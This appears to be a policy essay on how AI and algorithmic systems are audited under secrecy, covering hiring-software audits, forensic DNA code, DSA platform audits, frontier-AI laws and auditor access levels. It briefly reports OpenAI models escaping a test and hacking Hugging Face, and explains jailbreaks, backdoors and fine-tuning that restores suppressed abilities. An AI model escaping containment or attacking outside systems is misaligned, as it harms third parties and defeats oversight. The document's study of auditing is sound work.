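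The Northeastern team concluded that pymetrics had passed. At the company's request, they removed the section of their audit report on how pymetrics trained its models and referred readers to Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a peer-reviewed paper that describes the training in less detail. Four of the paper's co-authors are pymetrics employees. The team wrote the audit report alone, but publishing a paper with the company makes their independence harder to defend.

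Some critics doubted that this work should count as auditing. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a certification course for AI auditors, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that, without common standards, the pymetrics and HireVue reports were "a consulting gig". Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined the early audits and the incentives behind them, and argued that auditing would not produce accountability without standards and a regulator to enforce them.

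The scope of the pymetrics audit was a bigger limitation than the payment. The researchers assumed that pymetrics had given them representative material, although they watched an employee build and release a model in the same way. They left out models customised for particular clients. They also left out the company's yearly checks on models in use, so the audit covered how pymetrics built its models but not how real applicants fared.

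### Local Law 144 and pooled data

New York City's Local Law 144 bans using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool's outcomes for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the ban since July 2023. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the summary gives the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

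If a tool gives applicants a score, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median. This can be misleading if an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, because those who score just above the median won't get an interview.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says that an employer need not act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

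A published ratio can also be correct and still hide a disparity. Suppose that two employers use the same tool and an auditor combines their data:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Employer B | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.9 |

At employer A, women are half as likely as men to pass the screening, far below the four-fifths threshold. The combined ratio of 0.9 is above the threshold, and employer A could publish that figure.

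The city's rules allow an audit to use data from several employers, and an employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Under the department's guidance, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job. In the rules' example, a software vendor gives the auditor data from multiple employers, and the results appear in a single set of tables. The summary must explain where the data came from, so a careful reader could find out that the auditor had pooled it, but couldn't work out the ratio at employer A.

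Pooling can also create a disparity that neither employer has. If A selects 20% of both sexes and B selects 80% of both, but three quarters of the women apply to A and three quarters of the men apply to B, the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.54. Secrecy about the software causes neither error. Even a cryptographic proof that a secret model meets a fairness threshold would have the same weakness if its data were pooled.

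Pooling data across employers turned out to matter in assessing pymetrics' hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the software between 2018 and 2022. Across all employers, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics had also pooled the data and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

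The researchers then looked at each position separately, as they read the federal guidelines to require. They tested only positions where enough applicants had reported their race, and allowed for some low ratios appearing by chance among hundreds of positions. They found adverse impact on Black applicants at 82 of 772 positions, or 10.6%. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact on Asian applicants at 5.3% of positions.

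This does not prove that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. Adverse impact can be lawful if the employer has a good business reason for the test and no less discriminatory alternative, and the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. But it does make the earlier pass less reassuring. Northeastern's auditors had checked that models passed on a test group of past players, but the people who apply for a particular job may play differently, and some positions may have used customised models. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they did not see how pymetrics developed the models.

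Pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues the data for their study. It could demand that they remove confidential information from the paper, but it could not veto the findings. The contract bars the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended, so other scientists can't easily check the result. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they want legislators to consider making access compulsory. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*).

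### How many employers comply

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures required by Local Law 144 and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether this is so. An employer that publishes nothing might be breaking the law, might have concluded that the law does not apply, or might not use such software at all. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so the low counts do not show how many employers broke the law.

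A longer search found more reports but similar problems. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Employers had posted them in different parts of their websites, and some had overwritten an old report with a new one at the same address. When the researchers allowed for applicants whose race or sex was unknown, they also found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold.

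New York City's Local Law 144 specifies little about what the auditor must examine. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the auditor decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers a pymetrics tool and is posted on Paramount's website, follows the form of a financial audit. BABL AI gives an opinion on the company's assertions about its own bias testing, and makes the company responsible for the honesty of the documents it submits.

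The city has done little to make up for this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An IT firm's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the figures. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but when the comptroller's staff checked the same 32, they found at least 17 potential problems. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and operators on the city's complaint line sent only three of the comptroller's 12 test calls to the right place. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

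The comptroller's staff found those problems in public documents, so more disclosure by itself would not have helped much. Someone with the power to act also has to check what companies disclose.

### New York's DNA software in *United States v. Johnson*

A criminal defendant has a stronger claim to see secret software than a job applicant does, because the software's output may help to send the defendant to prison. The DNA on a gun or a door handle often comes from several people, and there may be very little of it. Programs that interpret such mixtures report a likelihood ratio:

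likelihood ratio = (probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the same results if the suspect did not)

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. A ratio below 1 favours the suspect. The program calculates a ratio for each of several locations in the genome and multiplies them together, so the choice of locations can greatly change the final ratio.

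The laboratory of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner wrote one of these programs, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and courts began hearing its results in 2011. The laboratory treated the code as proprietary. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues report in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019) that prosecutors used FST in more than 1,300 cases while defence teams tried for over five years to have an expert review it. The laboratory refused even when the defence teams offered to work under a protective order, which lets named experts read confidential material for a particular case but forbids them to pass it on.

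In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to hand over the code in *United States v. Johnson*, a gun possession case. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that was missing from the laboratory's published descriptions of FST. It dropped a location from the calculation, without alerting the analyst, if the DNA variants found there together made up at least 97% of the variants at that location in the population.

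Suppose, for example, that three locations give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.05. Their product is 10, which is weak evidence against the suspect. If the program drops the last location, which favours the suspect, the result rises to 200, and nobody reading the laboratory's report would know that a location had been left out.

Matthews and colleagues later measured the effect on samples with known contributors from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, or 24%. It skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. Adams and two defence lawyers co-wrote the paper and had an interest in the result, but the code was public by then, so others could repeat the test.

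In October 2017, the judge lifted the protective order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which then published the code. The laboratory defended FST as scientifically sound. It had tested the program on DNA from known people, and a state commission had approved it for use in 2010. By the time the code came out, the laboratory had switched to another program.

Adams found the function by reading the code. Neither the validation study nor the commission's approval had alerted defendants to it. FST's results were not necessarily wrong in most of the 1,300 cases, because dropping a location often changes the result little. Determining the effect in any one case would require rerunning the calculation with the missing location restored.

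### TrueAllele and *State v. Pickett*

TrueAllele, another program for interpreting DNA mixtures, belongs to Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh. New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder and relied on a TrueAllele analysis linking him to items the police had recovered. His lawyers asked to see the source code before a hearing on whether the program's results were reliable enough to use as evidence.

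Cybergenetics was willing to let a defence expert inspect the code, but it wanted to set the terms. The expert would view the code on a read-only computer while a company representative watched, and could take only handwritten notes. The expert would also have to accept liability of $1 million if anything confidential got out, even through carelessness.

These terms would have made a thorough review nearly impossible. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and the company's founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through it. He was arguing that reading the code was a poor way to test the program, but his estimate is also a reason to let experts search and run the code. Northeastern's researchers could do both with pymetrics's software, and they probably could not have staged their attacks with only a pen and paper.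 The $1 million penalty was also more than most academics could risk.

Perlin mainly argued that validation studies test the program better than a review of its source code would. In these studies, scientists run the program on DNA mixtures from known people and count how often it gets the answer wrong. Cybergenetics could cite dozens of them, some in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin also argued that the code was a trade secret and that rivals could copy years of work if it leaked.

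The argument about validation is partly right, because reading code cannot show how often a program errs in practice, and an expert may well miss a mistake among 170,000 lines. But a validation study covers only the program version and the kinds of mixture tested. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, found that studies supported using such programs only for mixtures with up to three contributors, where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The council also noted that the software's developers had done most of the studies.

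The trial judge sided with the company. In February 2021 New Jersey's appeals court reversed this and ordered the prosecution to give the defence the code and related documents under a protective order. The judges took the trade secret seriously but thought the order would protect it well enough. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," they wrote. They also cited FST and errors in a program called STRmix as evidence that DNA software in everyday use can contain faults. The ruling gave Pickett's experts access but did not find any error in TrueAllele.

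### Access by invitation and access by court order

The most important difference between the two kinds of access is who wants to find a fault. Adams worked for a defendant who would benefit if the software was found unreliable. ORCAA and the Northeastern team had no such client, and a vendor who expects a hostile audit can decline it. The Northeastern researchers partly made up for this by attacking the software and keeping their tests secret from the company. But they had agreed not to question the fairness rule itself, a limit that a defence expert would not normally accept.

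A judge can also overrule a company about what must stay secret. Cybergenetics had to accept review on terms it had resisted, whereas no one could require pymetrics to redact less. Frontier AI statutes likewise let the developer make the first redactions.

Even so, court-ordered review is a poor substitute for regular auditing. It comes late, as the 1,300 FST cases show, and it happens only when a defence team has the money and expertise to ask for it. A protective order can also prevent one expert's findings from reaching other defendants with the same problem. Until the judge lifted the order in *Johnson*, people whom FST had helped to convict could not read the code. Defence experts also look for reasons to doubt the software, so the faults they list don't measure how well it works overall.

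Job applicants rarely get even this far, because they would have to know that software had screened them before they could sue the employer and ask a court for the vendor's records. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants in New York often don't know that software is screening them.

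## Laws that require disclosure but allow redaction

Several recent laws make companies publish safety documents regularly but let them remove confidential parts first. A court order, by contrast, usually opens a company's records to one defendant, after something has gone wrong. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers large online platforms, has the longest record of these laws. Auditors began publishing their third annual round of reports in late 2026, and the European Commission has ruled on some of the conduct they examined, so readers can compare the auditors' conclusions with the regulator's. California's law on frontier AI took effect only in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027.

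### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The strictest DSA rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include Facebook, TikTok, X and the online marketplace AliExpress. The Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, so it will soon need a DSA auditor too.

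Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. Under Article 37 of the act, each company must then pay for an independent audit of whether it has met its duties. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and may not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If a conclusion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not.

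Under Article 42, the company must publish its risk assessment, the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit report. It may first remove information that is confidential, that would expose serious security weaknesses, or that could undermine public security or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator receive the complete version, along with the company's reasons for each removal. Nobody has to approve a removal before publication, but the regulators, unlike the public, can compare the two versions.

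The overall opinions are not very informative without the conclusions on individual duties, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts 19 negative opinions among the 21 platforms whose reports came out in late 2025. Yet KPMG (2026), which carries out DSA audits, puts the share of negative conclusions that year at only 6%, down from 11% the year before.

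### Two audits of X

X, formerly Twitter, has published audits by two firms that worked very differently. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) found that X had no established process for spotting "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. It also found that X had not properly assessed its policy of leaving some posts up but showing them to fewer people, or how its recommendation systems could add to systemic risks. Albert (2025) points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

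Article 37 gives auditors a right to the evidence, but X still redacted some of what it gave FTI. Redactions in the records made it impossible to tell whether X's senior managers took an active part in decisions about risk. FTI wrote that it could not reach reasonable assurance on this, but it rated X's compliance with the duty "positive with comments" because it had seen no evidence of a breach. In a financial audit, a gap in important evidence would have called for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. FTI also reported that it had collected less evidence in some areas because X considered material commercially or legally privileged.

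The public sees even less. In the published copy, the auditors' names and the evidence FTI listed for each conclusion are blanked out. Some of the findings also seem to have gaps. In a passage on users who abuse the complaints system, FTI mentions additional concerns about X's reporting, but the details appear to be missing. Readers can follow the outline of FTI's reasoning, but they cannot tell which documents it relied on, or whether a conclusion rests on X's records or on what X's staff told the auditors.

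X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired another firm, BDO.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten duties, all under investigation by the Commission. BDO said it could not design suitable tests without the evidence behind the investigation. This follows guidance from an industry group to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give opinions on systemic risk for the same reason. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is understandable, but the official reason is weak, because an auditor can report what its own evidence shows and say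 that the regulator may know more, as FTI had done.

BDO still had to call its overall opinion "negative", although it wrote that the result would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. X therefore received a negative opinion for the second year in a row, even though BDO had declined to look for the kind of serious failings that the first auditor had found.

BDO's report also makes X responsible for interpreting its duties and developing the benchmarks for meeting them. This is common in DSA audits, because the act does not define how thorough a risk assessment has to be. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these published benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first reports, since outsiders can at least criticise them. But an audit against a company's own benchmark mostly shows that the company did what it planned. For example,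 platforms must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

### Where the Commission disagreed with the auditors

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The table compares the Commission's findings with those of the two auditors.

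| Duty | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | European Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid deceptive design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Keep a searchable archive of adverts | Positive, partly with comments | No conclusion | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |
| Analyse and reduce systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |

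FTI and the Commission agreed on only one of the three breaches, and on different grounds. FTI objected that X had no process for finding manipulative designs. The Commission objected to X's blue checkmark, which people could buy without X meaningfully verifying who they were. FTI found that X's advert archive held the required information, including each advert's content and who had paid for it, but the Commission found that both were missing. The Commission had told X in July 2024, about six weeks before FTI finished, that it provisionally considered all three practices breaches.

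Secrecy does not explain these disagreements. Anyone can search a public archive of adverts, and researchers who had asked X for data could have described what happened. FTI either tested too little or read the law more leniently than the Commission did. The Commission could be wrong, and the headings of its decision (European Commission, 2026) include X's arguments that the evidence was insufficient and that a survey proved little. But the case shows that a critical auditor with legal rights of access can approve practices that a regulator later punishes.

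KPMG gave no opinion on systemic risk at AliExpress in the first round because the Commission was already investigating, so there is no audit opinion to compare. The Commission later fined the company €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The audit was therefore least informative about the risks that gave the regulator the most reason for concern.

A negative conclusion may not change much either. In 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but only a regulator or a court can compel the company to act.

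Readers of the published reports also can't tell how complete some figures are, even when the figures are accurate and unredacted. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the synthetic video on the platform or only the part that TikTok had caught.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the safety of frontier models. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on large developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

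A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to hire any. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers regularly send the same office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the state may withhold these summaries from people who file public-records requests.

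Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also allows redactions to protect public safety or comply with other laws. A developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as possible without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

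California's regulators have weaker access than the EU's, who automatically receive the complete report under the DSA. When Hattingh compared four state bills in September 2025, California's was the only one that gave the attorney general no express right to request the unredacted framework. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in an investigation, and it should still exist because of the five-year retention rule. But the attorney general would first need a reason to investigate, and an effective redaction may hide that reason.

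Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks but has no systematic way to check whether they do. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, reviews SB 53 after its first year and is more favourable. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies claim. The review calls the law "a critical first step" but recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it learns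 enough about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question, which matters for redaction because a company that writes a vague framework has little need to redact it.

These two assessments disagree less than they seem to. Californian officials can investigate and sue, and the law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company takes a legal risk if it lies in a published framework. But the state has no one whose regular job is to compare the framework with the company's records. Some people who worked on the Carnegie review have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, which gives them useful knowledge but makes the review less independent.

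Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same basic structure, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sums up as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

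Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 as well. From 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, a requirement no other state has, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois and New York drafts that Hattingh reviewed in 2025 allowed developers to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but required them to describe and justify what they removed. In Illinois the attorney general could request the full text, and in New York the state's homeland security division could too. Neither draft required officials to make such a request or explained what they could do if they thought a redaction was unjustified. New York's governor later signed an amended version that is closer to California's law.

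The draft Illinois bill would also have a "reputable third-party auditor" assess each year whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol and, in less depth, whether the protocol met the law's requirements, including the rules on redaction. Hattingh doubts that this would prevent overbroad claims of secrecy, because an auditor chosen by the developer may have neither the expertise nor the desire to decide what is really a trade secret.

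FTI's audit of X supports this doubt. The audit covered X's compliance with the DSA's redaction rule in its content moderation reports. FTI rated X positive, noting that X had confirmed that it removed nothing.

An auditor who reads only the published framework can check little more than a member of the public could. To check whether a company followed its framework, the auditor needs the unredacted text, the test results and the records of decisions to release models. Readers of the first Illinois reports will need to know which of these the auditor received and which the company refused, as they could from KPMG's report on Wirecard. If the developer also sets the benchmarks, as X did in its DSA audit, the audit will test whether the developer kept its promises but not whether those promises were adequate.

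### Article 78 and the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act relies more on disclosure to regulators than on publication. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers.

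In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that this favours companies. The act does not define "strictly necessary", so a company can claim that a request goes too far and force the regulator to dispute the claim to get the material. The company loses almost nothing by claiming confidentiality, and the act sets no timetable or procedure for settling the dispute. Gauci also complains that the act does not distinguish between publishing a secret and showing it to a regulator who must keep it confidential.

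The criticism is partly right. A fixed procedure would prevent delay, which matters when a model may be out of date within months. But Gauci names no case in which a company has used Article 78 to deny an AI regulator access. Article 78 mainly restricts what officials may ask for and what they may pass on. Other parts of the act let the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies that refuse.

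Gauci's best evidence is a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under a different law. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had cited trade secrets when it refused to explain an automated decision to the person it affected. The court held that a company cannot refuse simply by calling something a trade secret. A regulator or court must see the disputed information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The ruling concerned personal data, so it applies to frontier models only by analogy, but it suggests that European judges would be sceptical of a blanket refusal.

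A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, the code calls for evaluation by both the company's own staff and qualified independent outsiders, with enough access, information and time to do the job. A company may skip outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

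The company then sends a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations permit, or explain why the company used no outside evaluators. Companies have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The regulator is therefore entitled to more information under the code than under SB 53, while the public is entitled to less. This is reasonable if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read the reports critically, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it does.

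### Overbroad claims of secrecy and how to test them

Under all these laws, the company initially decides what is secret, and the state bills that Hattingh reviewed set out no procedure for contesting that decision. Hattingh's more fundamental objection is that even a valid claim of secrecy can do harm, because a company can redact a trade secret that the public needs to judge a risk and still comply fully with the law.

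Hattingh thinks the most important repair is the public-interest limit on trade-secret redactions. Hattingh also proposes a procedure for challenging redactions, in which the developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would compare them with the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to disclose the important part, and would then publish a revised version. Similar procedures already exist for hazardous chemicals. Companies that keep a chemical's identity secret may have to justify this to the federal government, and members of the public can petition for a review.

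Gauci wants to go further and put the burden of proof on the company, which would have 30 days to substantiate a claim of confidentiality. If it gave no adequate justification, the regulator would automatically get access to the material in a secure setting. Expert panels would help regulators understand it, as they do for the European Medicines Agency.

Companies can argue, as Monsanto did over its pesticide data, that forced publication takes their property. US courts have sometimes agreed, even where public health was at stake. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if this could reduce health risks. The state had never promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court concluded that the company could reasonably expect it, given how American law had treated tobacco companies.

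Hattingh uses this case to argue for acting early. If the first AI laws protect every trade secret, companies may later persuade a court that they invested on that understanding, and stricter laws will be harder to pass. A state could also make disclosure a condition of some benefit, such as protection from certain lawsuits, which companies would be free to decline. Neither approach is certain to survive a legal challenge.

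The property argument is much weaker against confidential review, which preserves a secret's commercial value. Companies can still object that officials may leak the material, or that several states will ask for the same documents in different forms. These objections are reasons for good security and common procedures, but they do not justify letting companies alone decide whether their redactions are valid.

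In its reply to FTI, X refused to act on the audit partly because the regulator had not yet said what the law required. Companies will be able to give the same reason under the new AI laws for years, and it will be reasonable as long as the standards are unclear. Regulators therefore need to publish guidance early if they want audits to have any effect.

### The US government's unpublished review framework

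The federal government has gone further than any of these companies by keeping its criteria for reviewing models secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, and by August 1 officials had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release. They previewed it to selected technology companies but did not publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers were mostly not invited.

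In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the secret US framework for evaluating AI. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have some idea of what the government wants, while everyone else has to guess. Another group, Protect Democracy, filed a freedom-of-information request and then sued. The government released 132 pages but blacked out nearly all the substance (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Little was readable apart from the names of two senior officials involved.

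The government could publish the parts of such a framework that cover the kinds of risk it tests for, the results that would cause concern and what happens when a model fails, and keep the test questions secret. There is a case for withholding the questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and a detailed test for help with biological weapons might itself be dangerous. But the government had already shown the framework to some of the companies whose models it would review, so the secrecy did more to exclude critics and small rivals than to stop large developers from preparing for the tests.

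Keeping the criteria for an audit secret does more damage than keeping the evidence secret. Investors never see an accountant's working papers, but they can read the accounting standards and know roughly what an unqualified opinion means. If the government announced that a model had passed a review with secret criteria, the public would not know whether the reviewers had looked for signs of deception, tested the model's hacking skills or only read the developer's report. Without the criteria, even the full test results would not show whether the model deserved to pass.

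## How much an auditor can detect at each level of access

An audit's criteria show what the auditor looked for, but whether the auditor could have found it depends on access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading every audit of a frontier AI company to show how far readers can rely on it. They define four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more, spends longer on the audit and relies less on the company's own claims.

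| Level | Access | Duration | Example of a claim it can support | Deception it should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Testers found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | None |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal signals; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Months at least | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
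| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and safety-related internal communications | Several years | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company, except by entirely new methods |

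Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

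The levels are meant to prevent what the proposal calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about the thing examined. For example, a company may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. The company may also loosen a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool after the audit, which can make the chatbot more dangerous even though the underlying model is the same. An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss both problems.

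The grades are based on expert judgement and comparisons with other industries, not on measurements of how many hidden problems auditors find at each level. Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in demand for deeper audits.

### The argument for private access

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier AI companies. Companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test, and readers can't tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld. Publishing everything would solve this, but it would expose model weights, security plans and other material that a company has good reason to keep confidential. Much of what companies could safely publish takes expertise to interpret. For example, a model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill or because the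 testers prompted it badly, and a layperson reading the transcript might not be able to tell which. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that independent experts read the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

The argument is strong for weights and security plans. It is weaker for evidence that only an expert can interpret, because the outside scientists in Cotra's case for disclosure could interpret it too. The argument also does not settle who decides which secrets are legitimate. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by proposing quick, independent mediation of access disputes. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also read the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself.

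### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) shaped the current debate over how much access auditors need. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send queries and read the answers. Auditors can find harmful answers this way, but they can't prove that a model will never give one, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Ordinary test sets are especially likely to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

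White-box access covers the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. An auditor can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), and a small number of examples can be enough to bring back harmful abilities that the developer's safety training had suppressed. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access and might include the probability the model gave to each word.

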